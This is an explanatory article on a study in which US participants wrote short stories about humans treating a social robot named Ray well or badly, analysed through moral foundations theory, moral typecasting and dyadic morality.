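# How people imagine humans mistreating robots: bodily damage, corrupted information, denied personhood and worship

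## What it means to think a robot can be wronged

Social robots are machines that interact with people by speech, gesture or both. Psychologists and communication researchers study how people behave towards these robots and what people think counts as treating one well or badly. To study the second question, Jaime Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, asked 442 United States residents to write very short stories in which a robot, Ray, meets a human. Some prompts asked for good treatment and some for bad. One writer, asked to imagine a human treating Ray unfairly, described Ray arriving at a deli in a party of four and the hostess asking whether they didn't mean three.

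Ray isn't damaged, has no use for a sandwich, and loses at most a chair. The story only works if the reader accepts that leaving Ray out of the count does something to Ray, and it isn't obvious what. Perhaps it insults Ray's companions instead. A reader who finds the scene natural might also still say no if asked directly whether a robot can suffer an injustice. Sorting this out requires some terms, most of them from moral philosophy.

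### Patients, agents and three separate questions

A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and bear responsibility for it. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong or benefit, and whose interests they should therefore take into account. Most adults are both, while a newborn is a patient but hardly an agent. *Moral Typecasting* (Gray and Wegner, 2009) uses the example of firing a rifle to illustrate moral patiency. The act differs morally depending on whether the rifle points at an old tin can, a duck, a kitten or a schoolyard, because these targets differ in whether anyone can be hurt. A robot is hard to place on this list because it is made of much the same material as the can but may greet people as a person would.

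People who argue about robots as moral patients are often arguing about different questions. One is whether a robot *can* be wronged, which depends on the machine itself. Many philosophers look for a capacity to feel pain or pleasure, while others would accept something more general, such as autonomy or the pursuit of goals. De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks (2022), in *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, assume that robots cannot suffer and do not value anything. Some philosophers are less confident, and hold that a robot might have emotion-like inner processes that humans cannot detect.

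Whether people should give a robot moral consideration is an ethical question that facts about the machine alone cannot settle. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has argued that giving robots moral status would be wrong because they would then compete with humans for resources and standing. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh and other defenders of a "social-relational" view base a robot's standing on how people relate to it, and much less on what is inside it. In *Robots with Moral Status?*, DeGrazia (2022) wanted philosophers to work through such questions well before the technology forces an answer.

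Perceived moral patiency is the degree to which an observer believes a robot can be wronged or benefited, whatever the robot is actually like. Banks locates it in the observer's mental model, the person's working picture of what robots are and how they function. The deli story is evidence about this perception. It cannot show that Ray has anything to lose at the deli or that a hostess ought to set a fourth place.

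Perceived patiency has itself been defined in two ways. In the 2021 paper, seeing a robot as a patient means believing that it can benefit or suffer at the hands of others. *Perceived Moral Patiency of Social Robots* (Banks and Bowman, 2023) presents a questionnaire for the same concept, but it measures how far people believe a robot *deserves* consideration. One item, reproduced in HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Patiency Scale (PMP)* (2024), reads "This robot should be treated as an equal." The questionnaire therefore puts the ethical question to laypeople. Someone can hold one belief without the other. They might think that a robot can be hurt but that nobody owes it anything, or that it deserves courtesy although nothing hurts it.

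### For the robot's sake, or for someone else's

A bystander who sees a man kick a delivery robot down a flight of steps might object for direct or indirect reasons. A direct reason is that the robot has interests of its own, or some value in itself. An indirect reason concerns harm to someone other than the robot. The company that owns the robot will have to pay for the damage. The kick may also coarsen the man, which is roughly what Kant thought about cruelty to dogs. Other people may suffer too, such as a child who is watching or the customer waiting for dinner.

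A parliament could give robots legal rights for indirect reasons, without any member believing that a robot minds what happens to it. The law already treats companies as persons, although nobody supposes that a company feels anything, and the resulting rights protect human beings. De Graaf and colleagues point out that robots might receive legal rights on the same basis.

So disapproval of robot abuse is by itself rather weak evidence that people see robots as moral patients. One way to test whether they do is to remove the other parties from the case: the owner doesn't care, the robot is due for scrap, and the street is empty. If the bystander still winces, the reason may be the robot itself. It may also be what the kick suggests about the kicker's character, which is the hardest concern to rule out because every version of the case includes the kicker. In the deli case, the companions are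 the obvious indirect victims, but the prompt asked for something unjust *to Ray*, so the writer had at least to present Ray as the one injured.

### Six kinds of moral intuition

A researcher who asked only about pain and damage would have missed the hostess. Moral foundations theory covers more kinds of wrong. It holds that moral judgments start as intuitions of several kinds, called foundations, each of which can be upheld or violated. The studies of robots use the five foundations of the established theory and a later addition, liberty, which Banks still calls a candidate. She reviewed earlier research and discussion about robots under each foundation. Examples are easy to find for all six, though some are more convincing than others.

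| Foundation and its violation | What it concerns | An example with a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Care / harm | The pains and pleasures of others, bodily or mental | People feel more empathy for a humanlike robot than for a machine-like one |
| Fairness / unfairness | Fair chances, and returning what others give | Children have said that robots deserve fair treatment, though not necessarily liberty or rights |
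| Loyalty / betrayal | Bonds within a family, team or nation | People are likelier to give away a robot's secret when its social behaviour is rudimentary |
| Authority / subversion | Deference to superiors and institutions | People side with a human when a human and a robot give conflicting instructions and the stakes are high |
| Purity / degradation | Contamination, and the wish to keep things clean or innocent | A virus or a glitch can play the part that infection plays in a body |
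| Liberty / oppression | Resistance to control and domination | Robots are by default at human command, so ordinary use can look like oppression |

Purity is hard to apply to robots because the theory ties it to living bodies. Authority is hard to apply for a different reason. People who follow a robot's instructions mostly trust its accuracy, as Banks remarks of the earlier experiments, and trusting a machine's accuracy doesn't imply thinking that it can be wronged. The foundations of care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while those of loyalty, authority and purity hold groups together. A robot could conceivably matter to people as a member of the team or a holder of rank without mattering much as an individual.

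### What typecasting predicts

The foundations classify kinds of treatment, while moral typecasting is a hypothesis about the roles people assign to the parties involved. Gray and Wegner propose that the more we see a being as a moral agent, the less we see it as a moral patient, and vice versa. They trace this to the structure of ordinary moral events, such as a theft or a rescue, in which one party acts and another is acted upon. It follows that someone cast as the agent will seem less sensitive to pain and pleasure, and someone cast as the patient will seem less open to blame or praise. It also follows that once people cast one party in a role, they tend to cast the other in the complementary one.

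In their opening experiment, 69 people read that Sam pushes a tray of glasses off a table and a shard cuts Roger's leg. Sam and Roger were each either 5 or 25 years old. Readers held the five-year-old Sam less responsible than the adult Sam and thought the five-year-old Roger felt more pain than the adult Roger. A large replication project, Many Labs 2, later confirmed a closely related result, that people hold an adult more responsible for harming a baby than a baby for harming an adult. FORRT's *Moral typecasting*, an entry in an atlas of replications, gives the difference as 0.95 standard deviations, compared with 0.80 in the original study. The finding is solid, but it is a weak test of the theory because anyone familiar with babies would have predicted it without the theory.

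In a 2007 survey that Gray and Wegner build on, people compared 13 characters, including a frog, an infant, God and a robot, on 18 mental capacities. The answers fell along two dimensions, experience (hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and the like) and agency (self-control, planning, memory and thought). People were most reluctant to harm the characters they rated high in experience and most willing to punish those they rated high in agency. They placed the robot near God, as an agent with little capacity for experience.

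On this hypothesis, a robot that someone hurts should move out of that position. Observers should credit it with more feeling, blame it less for whatever it did, and see the attacker as more fully responsible. A robot that people obey should stay where it is or move further towards agency. If it leads, judges and answers for the outcome, observers should find it harder to believe that an insult hurts it or that kindness does it any good. This second prediction is less clear for two reasons. First, typecasting concerns *moral* agency, which takes more than being good at a job, so the prediction is firmer for a robot judge than for a robot that gives directions. Second, a person who respectfully obeys a robot is doing something good to it, which makes the robot a patient even though its rank makes it an agent.

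In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), which covers ratings of 14 AI entities, perceived experience was associated with moral patiency more than twice as strongly as perceived agency was. But the association with agency was also positive, whereas a crude reading of typecasting implies a negative one. Gray and Wegner had allowed for this. They suggest rotating the two axes by 45 degrees, which gives one dimension for the total amount of mind (experience plus agency, E + A) and another for the balance between them (E − A). If patiency rises with both, say as a(E + A) + b(E − A), then the weight on experience is a + b and the weight on agency is a − b. When a is larger than b, agency increases patiency, but less than experience does. However, almost any ratings in which experience outweighs agency would fit this version of the hypothesis.

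### Why ask for stories

Questionnaires take less work than stories and are far easier to count, but people asked outright whether a robot is a moral patient tend to say no. Banks had found earlier that people judge a robot's good and bad behaviour much as they judge a human's, yet often won't explicitly grant the robot moral status. Koban and Banks (2023), in *It feels, therefore it is*, use a similar distinction for minds, between perceiving one, which is intuitive, and ascribing one, which is explicit. Someone who answers "no, it's a machine" may be reporting a definition, and can still write a scene in which a hostess snubs a robot and expect readers to see what is wrong with the snub.

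A story also supplies a situation. Banks and Bowman found that their questionnaire distinguishes what people think about a robot in a particular context from what they think about robots in general. A story also lets the respondent decide what matters. Researchers writing a questionnaire make that decision themselves, usually by borrowing from what matters to humans, and would probably not think to include an item about head counts in restaurants.

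Banks again relies on typecasting, this time for what it implies about the other party. If a writer makes the human the one who acts well or badly, then Ray is by implication the one who gains or loses, so what the humans do to Ray shows what the writer thinks can happen to a robot. This inference can fail, because people can write about an object's hurt feelings without believing it has any, and these writers were told to imagine someone wronging or benefiting Ray. Banks also excluded responses that rejected a prompt's premise altogether. This removed the firmest sceptics, so the number of stories on a theme doesn't measure how many people believe that a robot can be wronged.

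## The study that asked people for stories about good and bad treatment

Banks recruited her 442 writers in late 2020 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The sample roughly matched the United States population in sex, race, age and political ideology. She told them the half-hour survey was about "how robots might experience the world", which hints that robots do experience it in some way. She replaced 43 people who failed attention checks, wrote nonsense, looked like bots or didn't clearly address what she asked.

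Few of the 442 participants had much experience with social robots. Their average rating was 1.95 on a scale from 1 (no experience at all) to 7 (extremely high experience), so hardly any of the stories can be memories of real encounters. Participants presumably based their stories about Ray on films, news reports and what they knew about how people treat each other, their pets and their appliances. They still liked social robots moderately well, with an average rating of 4.77 out of 7.

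### Meeting Ray

Each respondent first watched a video of one of three robots. The humanlike one was a Robothespian, from the British firm Engineered Arts, with a projector that gave it a woman's face. The animal-like one was Hexa, a six-legged, spider-like machine from the Chinese company Vincross. For the machine-like one, Banks looked at what robots rated among the least humanlike in a database had in common, then chose Clicbot, from KEYi Tech, set up with one eye and no way to move around. All three robots introduced themselves as Ray and gave the same speech in the same synthetic female voice.

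In the speech, Ray explains that it exists in the world in some ways like humans and in other ways not. It has a sophisticated body and computing equipment, so it can take part in various activities, and when it goes out it looks for things that are special and interesting. Banks wrote the script to make it possible, but not necessary, to think of Ray as a moral patient. The script probably favors that view slightly, because a machine that goes looking for interesting things sounds as if it has preferences, which people can thwart.

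After giving their first impressions, respondents received prompts for three of the six moral foundations, chosen at random. Each prompt was also randomly chosen to be about either good treatment (an upholding prompt) or bad treatment (a violating prompt). One person might write about care, betrayal and liberty, and another about harm, authority and degradation. Every prompt began with Ray going out into the world as usual and meeting a human. For harm, respondents described what it would look like for the human to treat Ray "with harshness and disregard for its physical, mental or emotional well-being". For degradation, they described a human who "degrades, spoils, or otherwise pollutes or contaminates Ray". They answered each prompt with a story of three to five sentences.

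Three stories each from 442 people makes 1,326 stories, or about 110 per prompt and only about 37 for each combination of prompt and robot. With so many combinations, Banks did not set out to compare them. She used three robots so that the results wouldn't depend on the quirks of one machine, and she pooled the stories about all three.

### From stories to themes

To analyse the stories, Banks used thematic analysis, in which the researcher draws the categories out of the texts instead of starting from a fixed list. She took the stories for each prompt separately and worked through six stages:

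1. She read the stories closely.
2. She gave a code to each distinct thing that a human in them did, intended or felt towards Ray.
3. She merged duplicate codes.
4. She grouped the remaining codes by similarity of meaning into categories, the categories into subthemes, and the subthemes into themes.
5. She checked the themes against the original stories.
6. She named and defined them.

If a man in a harm story kicks Ray and then mocks it, the kick and the mockery receive separate codes and go into separate themes, physical attack and verbal attack. A theme had to help answer the research question and appear in at least 10% of the coded material for its prompt. Because Banks was interested in what humans do to robots, she named every theme with a verb whose subject is the human.

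| Prompt, and the treatment it asks for | Themes, with number of mentions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| **Care:** kindness and gentleness | Engage 126, Affirm 92, Guard 75 | 293 |
| **Harm:** harshness and disregard | Attack physically 131, Attack verbally 54, Objectify 51 | 236 |
| **Fairness:** justice, equal rights or opportunities | Humanize 84, Elevate 48, Redress 34 | 166 |
| **Unfairness:** injustice, denial of rights or opportunities | Separate 108, Compromise 76, Delete 44 | 228 |
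| **Loyalty:** faithfulness and devotion | Bond 106, Protect 91, Serve 77 | 274 |
| **Betrayal:** disloyalty | Exploit 73, Deceive 62, Discard 45 | 180 |
| **Authority:** obedience, or respect for Ray's status or expertise | Acquiesce 99, Venerate 91, Petition 53 | 243 |
| **Subversion:** disobedience, sabotage or disrespect | Resist 41, Invalidate 29, Reject 24 | 94 |
| **Purity:** keeping Ray clean, innocent or uncontaminated | Preserve 123, Manage 101, Curate 36 | 260 |
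| **Degradation:** spoiling or contaminating Ray | Injure 68, Corrupt 53, Manipulate 29 | 150 |
| **Liberty:** helping Ray to be free and independent | Cultivate 97, Cede 45, Construct 32 | 174 |
| **Oppression:** enslaving or constraining Ray | Restrict 66, Diminish 35, Force 32 | 133 |

Compromise means putting Ray at risk or taking something it is entitled to, Petition means asking for its help, and Cede means ceasing to interfere with it. Delete covers treating Ray as if it were nobody, as the hostess at the deli does.

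All 12 analyses ended with exactly three themes, more likely because of a decision about when to stop merging categories than because of the stories themselves. Another analyst could have stopped at two or five.

The upholding prompts produced 1,410 mentions and the violating prompts 1,021. This difference doesn't show that people find it easier to imagine being kind to a robot than being cruel to one, because a single story can contain several mentions. Physical attack alone has 131 mentions from roughly 110 harm stories, so some stories must count more than once. Kindness may also take more steps to describe. A story in which a human smiles at Ray, asks how it is and goes for a walk with it produces more mentions than one in which a human throws Ray into a fire, even if both writers found the task equally easy.

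The totals also exclude themes that fell below Banks's 10% threshold and stories that she considered unusable. If bad treatment came in more varieties, more of it would have fallen below the threshold. She doesn't report how many usable stories each prompt produced, so readers can't convert the totals into a rate per story.

The difference is also uneven. Authority and subversion account for 149 of the 389 extra mentions on the upholding side, while fairness has more mentions for unfair treatment (228) than for fair treatment (166). Subversion may be a hard prompt, because a writer has to imagine that Ray has some authority before a human can undermine it.

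### One queue, three prompts

Answers to three different prompts include a scene in which somebody cuts in front of Ray in a queue, or a very similar one. In one fairness story, the queue-jumper feels free to cut in because Ray isn't real, and the fairness lies in a second human defending Ray. In another, somebody helps Ray claim its spot. Under the unfairness prompt, there may be no rescuer, and the lost place counts as a resource taken from Ray, under the same theme as theft. Under the subversion prompt, cutting in is a way of physically resisting Ray's authority, and Ray loses rank.

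The act is the same each time. The prompt named the sort of wrong the writers should look for, and because Banks coded each prompt's stories separately, the prompt also limited the themes she could assign them. So the table doesn't show that people have six separate ideas about mistreating robots. Physical violence is an even clearer example, appearing under harm, unfairness, betrayal, subversion and degradation. It seems to be many people's stock idea of treating a robot badly, whichever moral word the prompt uses.

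A place in a queue belongs to whoever got there first, regardless of what they feel, so a writer can describe someone wronging Ray in a queue without deciding whether Ray feels anything.

Some themes come almost directly from the wording of the prompts. The authority prompt mentions obedience, which became a subtheme. The oppression prompt mentions enslaving and constraining, and Banks found forced labour and restricted movement in the stories. Themes that don't appear in the prompts are better evidence of the writers' own ideas. The authority prompt mentions respect but not worship, so the writers whose humans worship Ray came up with that themselves.

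### What the prompts take for granted

The prompts assumed that Ray could be mistreated and asked what that would look like. Banks left out stories that rejected this premise. *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* gives the rules for exclusion but not the number of stories excluded, though others could check this using the data and coding notes she put online. Banks may also have removed a few sceptics earlier, since people had to address the prompts clearly to stay in the sample. This earlier loss can't have been large, because the 43 participants she replaced are about 9% of the 485 who took part, and they include bots and people who weren't paying attention.

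Scepticism did enter the data in another way, through stories in which a human tells Ray that it isn't real or is just a robot. Banks counted this as objectifying Ray, one of the three themes under harm. A sceptic would consider the remark a statement of fact, but the table lists it as mistreatment. Banks's reading is reasonable for answers to the harm prompt, because the writers had been asked to describe harm. But the stories don't show whether the writers side with Ray or with the human.

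People can imagine a robot being mistreated without believing that it can experience much. When people rated AI systems in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, they gave many of them about as much capacity for experience as a rock. Even the highest-rated, a robot dog called Jennie, scored far below an ant. The comparison with Banks's study is loose because the participants and machines were different. Banks also asked her respondents to reflect on their answers, which might show how seriously they meant them, but she didn't analyse those reflections in the 2021 paper.

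A comparison group would also have helped. Banks did not ask anyone to write about a car or a teddy bear called Ray. People protect cars, clean them and scratch them out of spite, so several of her themes would probably have appeared in stories about cars, though probably not others, such as petitioning for legal rights. Without such stories, it is hard to distinguish what people think about robots in particular from what they can make up about any named object.

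Banks coded the stories herself and reports no second coder, so we don't know how often another reader would have sorted them the same way. She acknowledges that a researcher's outlook shapes such work, that hers is one of many possible interpretations, and that she couldn't ask the writers what they had meant. She adds that other prompts or robots might have drawn out different stories. Her respondents saw Ray only in a short video with no context.

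The stories also reflect when and where they were written. In some, a human contaminates Ray by coughing on it without a mask. Banks treats the results as a starting point, limited to the United States in late 2020, and expects people's ideas to change with technology and culture. Few of her respondents can have talked with a fluent chatbot by then, and people who have since might write different stories about being rude to a machine.

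The study holds up well as a catalogue of ideas despite these weaknesses. If somebody wrote that it would be unfair to void Ray's warranty, then at least one American in 2020 had that idea, however Banks sorted it and whoever else she excluded. The weaknesses would make the study close to worthless as an opinion poll, but Banks doesn't offer it as one.

### Whether Ray's body made a difference

The study pooled the three robots, which left open whether people would treat a robot with a face differently from a mechanical spider. Experiments give some reason to expect that they would. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026), a paper on reactions to robot abuse, cites several in which people felt more empathy and moral concern for more humanlike robots.

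The stories don't follow this pattern. In *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies*, Banks (2025) went back to them and compared the three body types across 36 forms of good and bad treatment, the same number as the themes in the table. She found almost no differences, and the two exceptions both concern liberty. Stories about the spider-like robot were the most likely to have humans cede things to it, and stories about the humanlike robot were the most likely to have humans build freedom into it. Banks suspects that the first result reflects a wish to keep away from the spider-like robot and has little to do with respect for its independence. For the second, she suggests that people may pass on freedom, which they value, to a machine that resembles them.

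Neither exception is strong evidence. Comparing 36 themes at the conventional 5% significance level would produce about two differences by chance alone, so both would need to survive a correction for the number of tests. Banks's explanations are also guesses made after the fact.

The near absence of differences is a little less striking than it looks, because the three Rays shared a name, a script and a woman's voice. The voice may have made even the one-eyed Clicbot seem fairly human. There may also have been too few stories to detect a modest effect of body type. If Banks compared each theme only within the stories for its own prompt, she had about 39 stories per robot. A theme that occurred in 30% of the stories about one robot would then have to occur in roughly 60% of those about another before a test could reliably detect the difference.

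The result is also compatible with the experiments on empathy, because Banks coded whether a kind of treatment was present in a story, not how much the writer minded it. Someone may think a human could kick either robot, yet find the kick much worse to watch when the robot has a face.

The 2025 paper counts 1,395 stories by 465 respondents, exactly three each, but the 2021 paper has 442 respondents. The 23 extra people can't be everyone Banks had removed, because restoring all 43 would give 485. The abstract of the 2025 paper doesn't explain the difference. The extra 69 stories, about 5% of the total, are unlikely to have changed the overall result.

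Mónica Estrella, whom Banks mentored, did find contrasts between the robots in the writers' choice of words. Her poster has the same main title as Banks and Bowman's questionnaire paper, *Perceived Moral Patiency of Social Robots*. She ran the stories about each robot through topic modelling, a statistical method for finding groups of words that tend to occur together, then listed the most frequent words and read them in context. For one robot, apparently the humanlike one, writers who imagined harm thought more of giving it false information than of hurting its body. Physical harm was more prominent in the stories about the other two, where writers most often had humans "break" one and "knock" the other over. Estrella thought people saw the robot that humans broke in the stories as the most defenceless of the three.

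Some of this may have more to do with shape than with moral standing, since only an upright robot can be knocked over. It also fits with Banks's result, because she coded both breaking a robot and knocking it over as physical attack, which removes the difference in wording. The finding about false information is harder to reconcile with her result. Giving Ray false information and damaging its body fall under different themes, so a real difference should have shown up in Banks's comparison. Estrella reports no statistical test of the contrast and relied on her own reading of the most common words. Banks's comparison, which covered each form of treatment, is the better guide until someone tests the difference directly.

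## Stories of damaged bodies and corrupted information

In much of the bad treatment in the stories, humans either damage Ray's body or tamper with its information, meaning what it senses, what it knows and what its software makes it do. Damage to the body is more common. Physical attack accounts for 131 of the 236 mentions under harm, more than any other theme in the study. Tampering with information is harder to classify because it isn't clear, for example, what happens to Ray when somebody teaches it to swear.

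### From kicks to coughs

In the direct attacks, humans break, smash, kick or hit Ray with their own bodies or with a tool. One tries to expose its wires to make it malfunction. In the indirect attacks, they throw things at Ray, send it to the ground, or put it in the trash or a fire. In one story, a human puts a bag on Ray "to stress her motor functions", overloading the motors without anyone striking Ray.

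Other writers imagined less violent damage, some in response to the same harm prompt and some to the unfairness prompt. In one story, somebody takes parts off Ray and sells them at the junk yard for scrap metal. In another, Ray is charging at a free power outlet when a man tells her to beat it, and he may also pick her up and plug in his phone. In a third, a human treats Ray in a way that would violate "whatever warranty was given". *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* classifies the outlet and warranty stories under the unfairness theme "compromise".

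In the degradation stories, humans melt Ray, spill things on it and leave it exposed to the elements. They cover it with graffiti "as they might do to a bathroom wall". Some try to infect it by sneezing, spitting or urinating on it, or by coughing on it without a mask.

Good treatment of the body is mostly the opposite of this mistreatment. Humans in the care stories guard Ray (75 mentions) by protecting its processors, handling it gently, checking whether it needs maintenance, and drying or repairing it when something goes wrong. They free it when it gets stuck. If Ray is lost, someone looks up the way on a phone and walks there with it. A few humans try to feed it. Loyal humans give it a daily "nice cleaning with an alcohol wipe", and humans in the theme preserve (123 mentions) also clean it to keep it pure.

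### A feeling body, a working machine or someone's property

Damage to a robot could matter because the robot feels it, because the robot stops working, or because the owner has to pay. Writers rarely say which they mean, but the details of their stories give some clues.

The fragments Banks quotes about bodily damage mention wires, motors and malfunctions, but rarely pain. Her list of injuries does include torture, which makes little sense unless the victim can feel it. Leaving out pain also doesn't prove much in such short stories, since people who describe a man kicking a dog don't usually add that it hurts the dog.

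The harm in the scrap-metal story seems to be the loss of Ray's working parts, which happens whether or not Ray feels anything. Banks places the story under "objectify", where the human need not intend harm. The human in this story wants the money and doesn't think Ray can experience harm. The writer still offered the scene as an example of harm, so the writer and the human in the story may disagree about Ray.

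The warranty is harder to interpret. A manufacturer ordinarily gives a warranty to the buyer, so voiding it harms whoever would have to pay for the repair. That would make Ray someone's property and the unfairness indirect. But, as with the deli story, the prompt asked for an injustice to Ray, and the phrase "whatever warranty was given" doesn't settle who received it. Banks compares the warranty to a human right to healthcare, because both guarantee that somebody will repair a damaged body. She calls such ideas boundary objects, concepts definite enough to have a particular meaning in two different worlds and loose enough to fit both. On this reading, the writer can say that Ray is entitled to repair without deciding whether it suffers when it breaks. The reading is attractive, but it relies heavily on half a sentence.

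Graffiti need not hurt Ray or stop it working. The comparison with a bathroom wall suggests that the wrong is using Ray as a surface, which would insult a person or leave a robot's owner with a cleaning bill. Infection is a stranger case because Ray can't catch a cold. Liquid might get into its electronics, though, and a contaminated robot might pass germs to the next person who touches it, making a human the victim. Researchers have studied this risk of contamination in companion robots in care homes, and it would have been on many people's minds in late 2020.

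Banks also saw a motive in the degradation stories that doesn't fit any of the three possibilities. Although the writers didn't always say so, she thought the humans in these stories wanted to break Ray's body down into parts that were less offensive, threatening or unappealing than the whole robot. If so, these humans treat Ray as the thing that pollutes.

Together, the details suggest that respondents saw Ray as a working machine, since most of what humans do to Ray's body in the printed fragments either impairs its operation or keeps it running. But a writer could still be concerned for Ray's own sake and think of good working order as something that benefits Ray. One respondent would give Ray a squirt of oil "as I would give a dog a treat", which is meant for the dog's benefit, whereas an owner changes a car's oil for the owner's benefit.

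### Hacking, slurs and false data

The theme "corrupt" has 53 mentions under the degradation prompt. It covers distorting the information inside Ray or exposing Ray to bad information from outside. In some stories, humans hack Ray, trying to reprogram it to do what it is "not intended to do or designed to do". In others, they try to get it to swear or say something racist because people will laugh. Telling Ray that it is unnatural also counts as corruption. Banks separates this from the verbal attacks in the harm stories because the speaker is clearly trying to tear Ray down with words.

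In the hacking stories, damage means a departure from Ray's design. A hacked robot may run perfectly well and feel no worse, but it now does something its makers didn't intend. The slur stories need a different explanation, because a robot that can repeat a slur is arguably working as designed. Repeating the slur damages something like Ray's innocence or its good name. It also hurts the people the slur insults, which may be why the joke seems nasty.

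In the theme "manipulate" (29 mentions), humans get Ray to do wrong. They use it to rob people, spy on them, pollute or cast illegal votes, often for their own entertainment, profit or revenge. Moral typecasting would suggest that people see a robber as an agent and therefore not much as a victim. The writers make Ray a victim, as well as the people it robs, by putting a human behind the crime, like an adult who sends a child into a shop to steal.

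Manipulate also covers interfering with Ray's senses. In one story a human covers its face so that it can't see:

> "She would not understand what had happened"

Ray then either reports a camera malfunction or keeps trying until the battery runs out. The camera works, and Ray isn't in pain. The scene is sad because Ray goes on looking for a fault that doesn't exist. The writer describes Ray both as a mind that fails to understand and as a machine that files a fault report, and seems to see no conflict between the two.

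Deception appears mainly under betrayal, where it has 62 mentions. Humans promise Ray something and don't deliver, give it something and take it back, or invite it somewhere to endanger it. Banks found that they mostly do this for its own sake rather than for gain. In one story, Ray is tending bar and a human gives it a recipe for a drink nobody would want. Under subversion, somebody alters the data so that Ray abandons an accurate analysis. The aim there is to make Ray look incompetent, ideally in front of an audience.

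A human can deceive Ray only if Ray believes things and relies on them, which is why nobody thinks that holding a match to a thermostat deceives or betrays it. Belief and reliance belong with thought and memory, which people attribute to robots much more readily than pain. Stories about false information therefore let a writer show Ray being wronged through capacities that people already think it has. This may be part of their appeal, although the counts don't show that writers preferred them to stories about kicking.

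In the protective stories, humans treat Ray's mind as impressionable. Under the theme "manage" (101 mentions), they decide which experiences Ray has and how it understands them. They steer it away from the seedier parts of the city and sugar-coat what it does see. Under "curate" (36 mentions), they choose its media. They allow the Hallmark Channel, love songs, "the best cartoons" and *Leave It to Beaver*, a family comedy from the 1950s, but not the internet, commercials or books about murder. Safe topics of conversation include the weather and favourite colours, while poverty, crime, pollution and death are off limits.

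A human who hides the murder books may be acting like a parent and sparing Ray's feelings, but Banks also points to a more practical motive. What goes into a robot affects what comes out, so controlling Ray's inputs also protects its future customers.

### When the same act helps and harms

Nearly everything that corrupts Ray in one story benefits it in another.

| What the human does | As good treatment | As bad treatment |
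|---|---|---|
| Alters Ray's software | **Liberty:** to free it from control | **Degradation:** to make it act against its design |
| Shuts Ray away | **Purity:** to keep the world from contaminating it | **Oppression:** to control it or keep it secret |
| Withholds information | **Purity:** to spare it knowledge of abuse, crime and death | **Unfairness and oppression:** to deny it a resource or limit its experience |
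| Gives Ray a false picture | **Purity:** to soften the world's harsh realities | **Betrayal:** to confuse or disadvantage it |

The second row is the starkest because the confinement looks the same whether the human wants to keep Ray pure or to oppress it. A human who wants to keep Ray pure puts it in a box, a case or a secret place, and one writer explains that "being anywhere in the world would contaminate Ray". A human who oppresses Ray puts it in a box, a room or a cage, sometimes also to hide it.

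Ray's purpose doesn't fully explain the difference between the two readings. It would explain why reprogramming counts as degradation when it makes Ray do something nobody designed it for. But the liberating humans also change Ray's hardware or software, and a robot built to take orders isn't fulfilling its makers' purpose when it stops taking them. Purpose doesn't explain the box either. Ray said in its introduction that it goes out to look for special and interesting things, and confinement defeats that purpose as much in the purity stories as in the oppression stories.

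Ray's wishes are a better guide to the oppression stories, in some of which humans force it to act against its will. They are a poor guide to the purity stories, because Banks includes both voluntary and involuntary containment under "preserve", so some humans lock Ray up for its own good without its consent. When humans change Ray's software, it is also unclear whether to consult its wishes from before or after the change. If a programmer makes Ray want independence, Ray will presumably approve afterwards, but a programmer who made it love servitude could claim the same approval. Some liberators simply command Ray to be free, apparently without considering its earlier wishes.

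In every row of the table, the two columns differ in the human's aim. The humans on the left act for Ray's benefit as they understand it, while those on the right want control, amusement, revenge or some advantage over Ray. However, the prompts largely fixed that aim. A person who had to write about keeping Ray pure was bound to imagine a well-meaning human, whatever that human then did. The pattern shows that writers can easily attach either motive to the same act, but it doesn't show that motive would determine how a reader who hadn't seen the prompt would judge the act.

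Separating the human's aim, what Ray wants and what Ray gets would take stories in which they conflict. An affectionate owner might keep Ray in a padded case for ten years while it asks to leave. A vandal might scramble Ray's software for fun and accidentally remove the code that made it obey. If readers judge the owner kind and the vandal cruel, the human's aim matters most to them. If they pity the robot in the case and congratulate the one that no longer has to obey, they care more about what Ray wants or gets. I can only guess how readers would respond, but people routinely recognise well-meant oppression among humans, and the padded case looks like an example.

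### Is purity a separate concern for robots?

Moral foundations theory treats purity, the wish to keep things clean and uncontaminated, as distinct from the wish to prevent harm. When Banks asked writers for stories of degradation, or contamination, injury was the most frequent theme, with 68 of 150 mentions. This is roughly what one would expect if violating purity were only a special kind of harm.

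Schein and Gray (2017), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, defend that view for morality in general. Gray also helped to devise moral typecasting, and the two hypotheses share the same picture of an agent acting on a patient. Dyadic morality adds that people judge acts by how closely they resemble a template of harm, in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable patient. Schein and Gray begin with an invented verb:

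> "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried."

Readers immediately condemn the man, even though they don't know what gishing is, because they can see an agent, a victim and apparent damage. The theory also requires that an act break a norm and arouse bad feeling, but harm is what makes an odd or unpleasant act immoral.

On this account, the foundations are categories of values, as genres are categories of music, and do not each have a separate mental mechanism. People object to impurity because they believe it leads to physical, mental or spiritual damage. Schein and Gray argue that the case for a separate purity mechanism relied on bizarre acts, such as eating one's dog, that researchers assumed were harmless but participants saw as substantially harmful.

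The theory offers an explanation for the 68 injuries. In SPSP's post *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, Schein and Gray summarise their view that people judge an act by comparing it with a prototype of harm, and condemn it more firmly the closer it matches. A writer looking for an example of degrading treatment would naturally think of the prototype first, and an attack on a body is about as close to it as an act can get.

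Dyadic morality can also account for the spitting. In three studies reported in *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, Schein, Ritter and Gray found that perceived harm explained the connection between finding an act disgusting and condemning it, in many cases completely. This suggests that people would condemn spitting on Ray to the extent that they think it damages something. But dyadic morality also holds that condemning an act leads people to see harm in it, which weakens this evidence, because a statistical link between the two judgments doesn't show which came first.

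Haidt, Graham and Ditto, who defend moral foundations theory, replied to Schein and Gray on the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They accuse the dyadic theorists of advertising the strong claim that people understand all of morality through harm, but testing a weak claim that hardly anyone denies. The weak claim is that harm is central, meaning it is more common or comes to mind more easily than other concerns. They compare this to Volkswagen's diesel engines, which ran differently during emissions tests.

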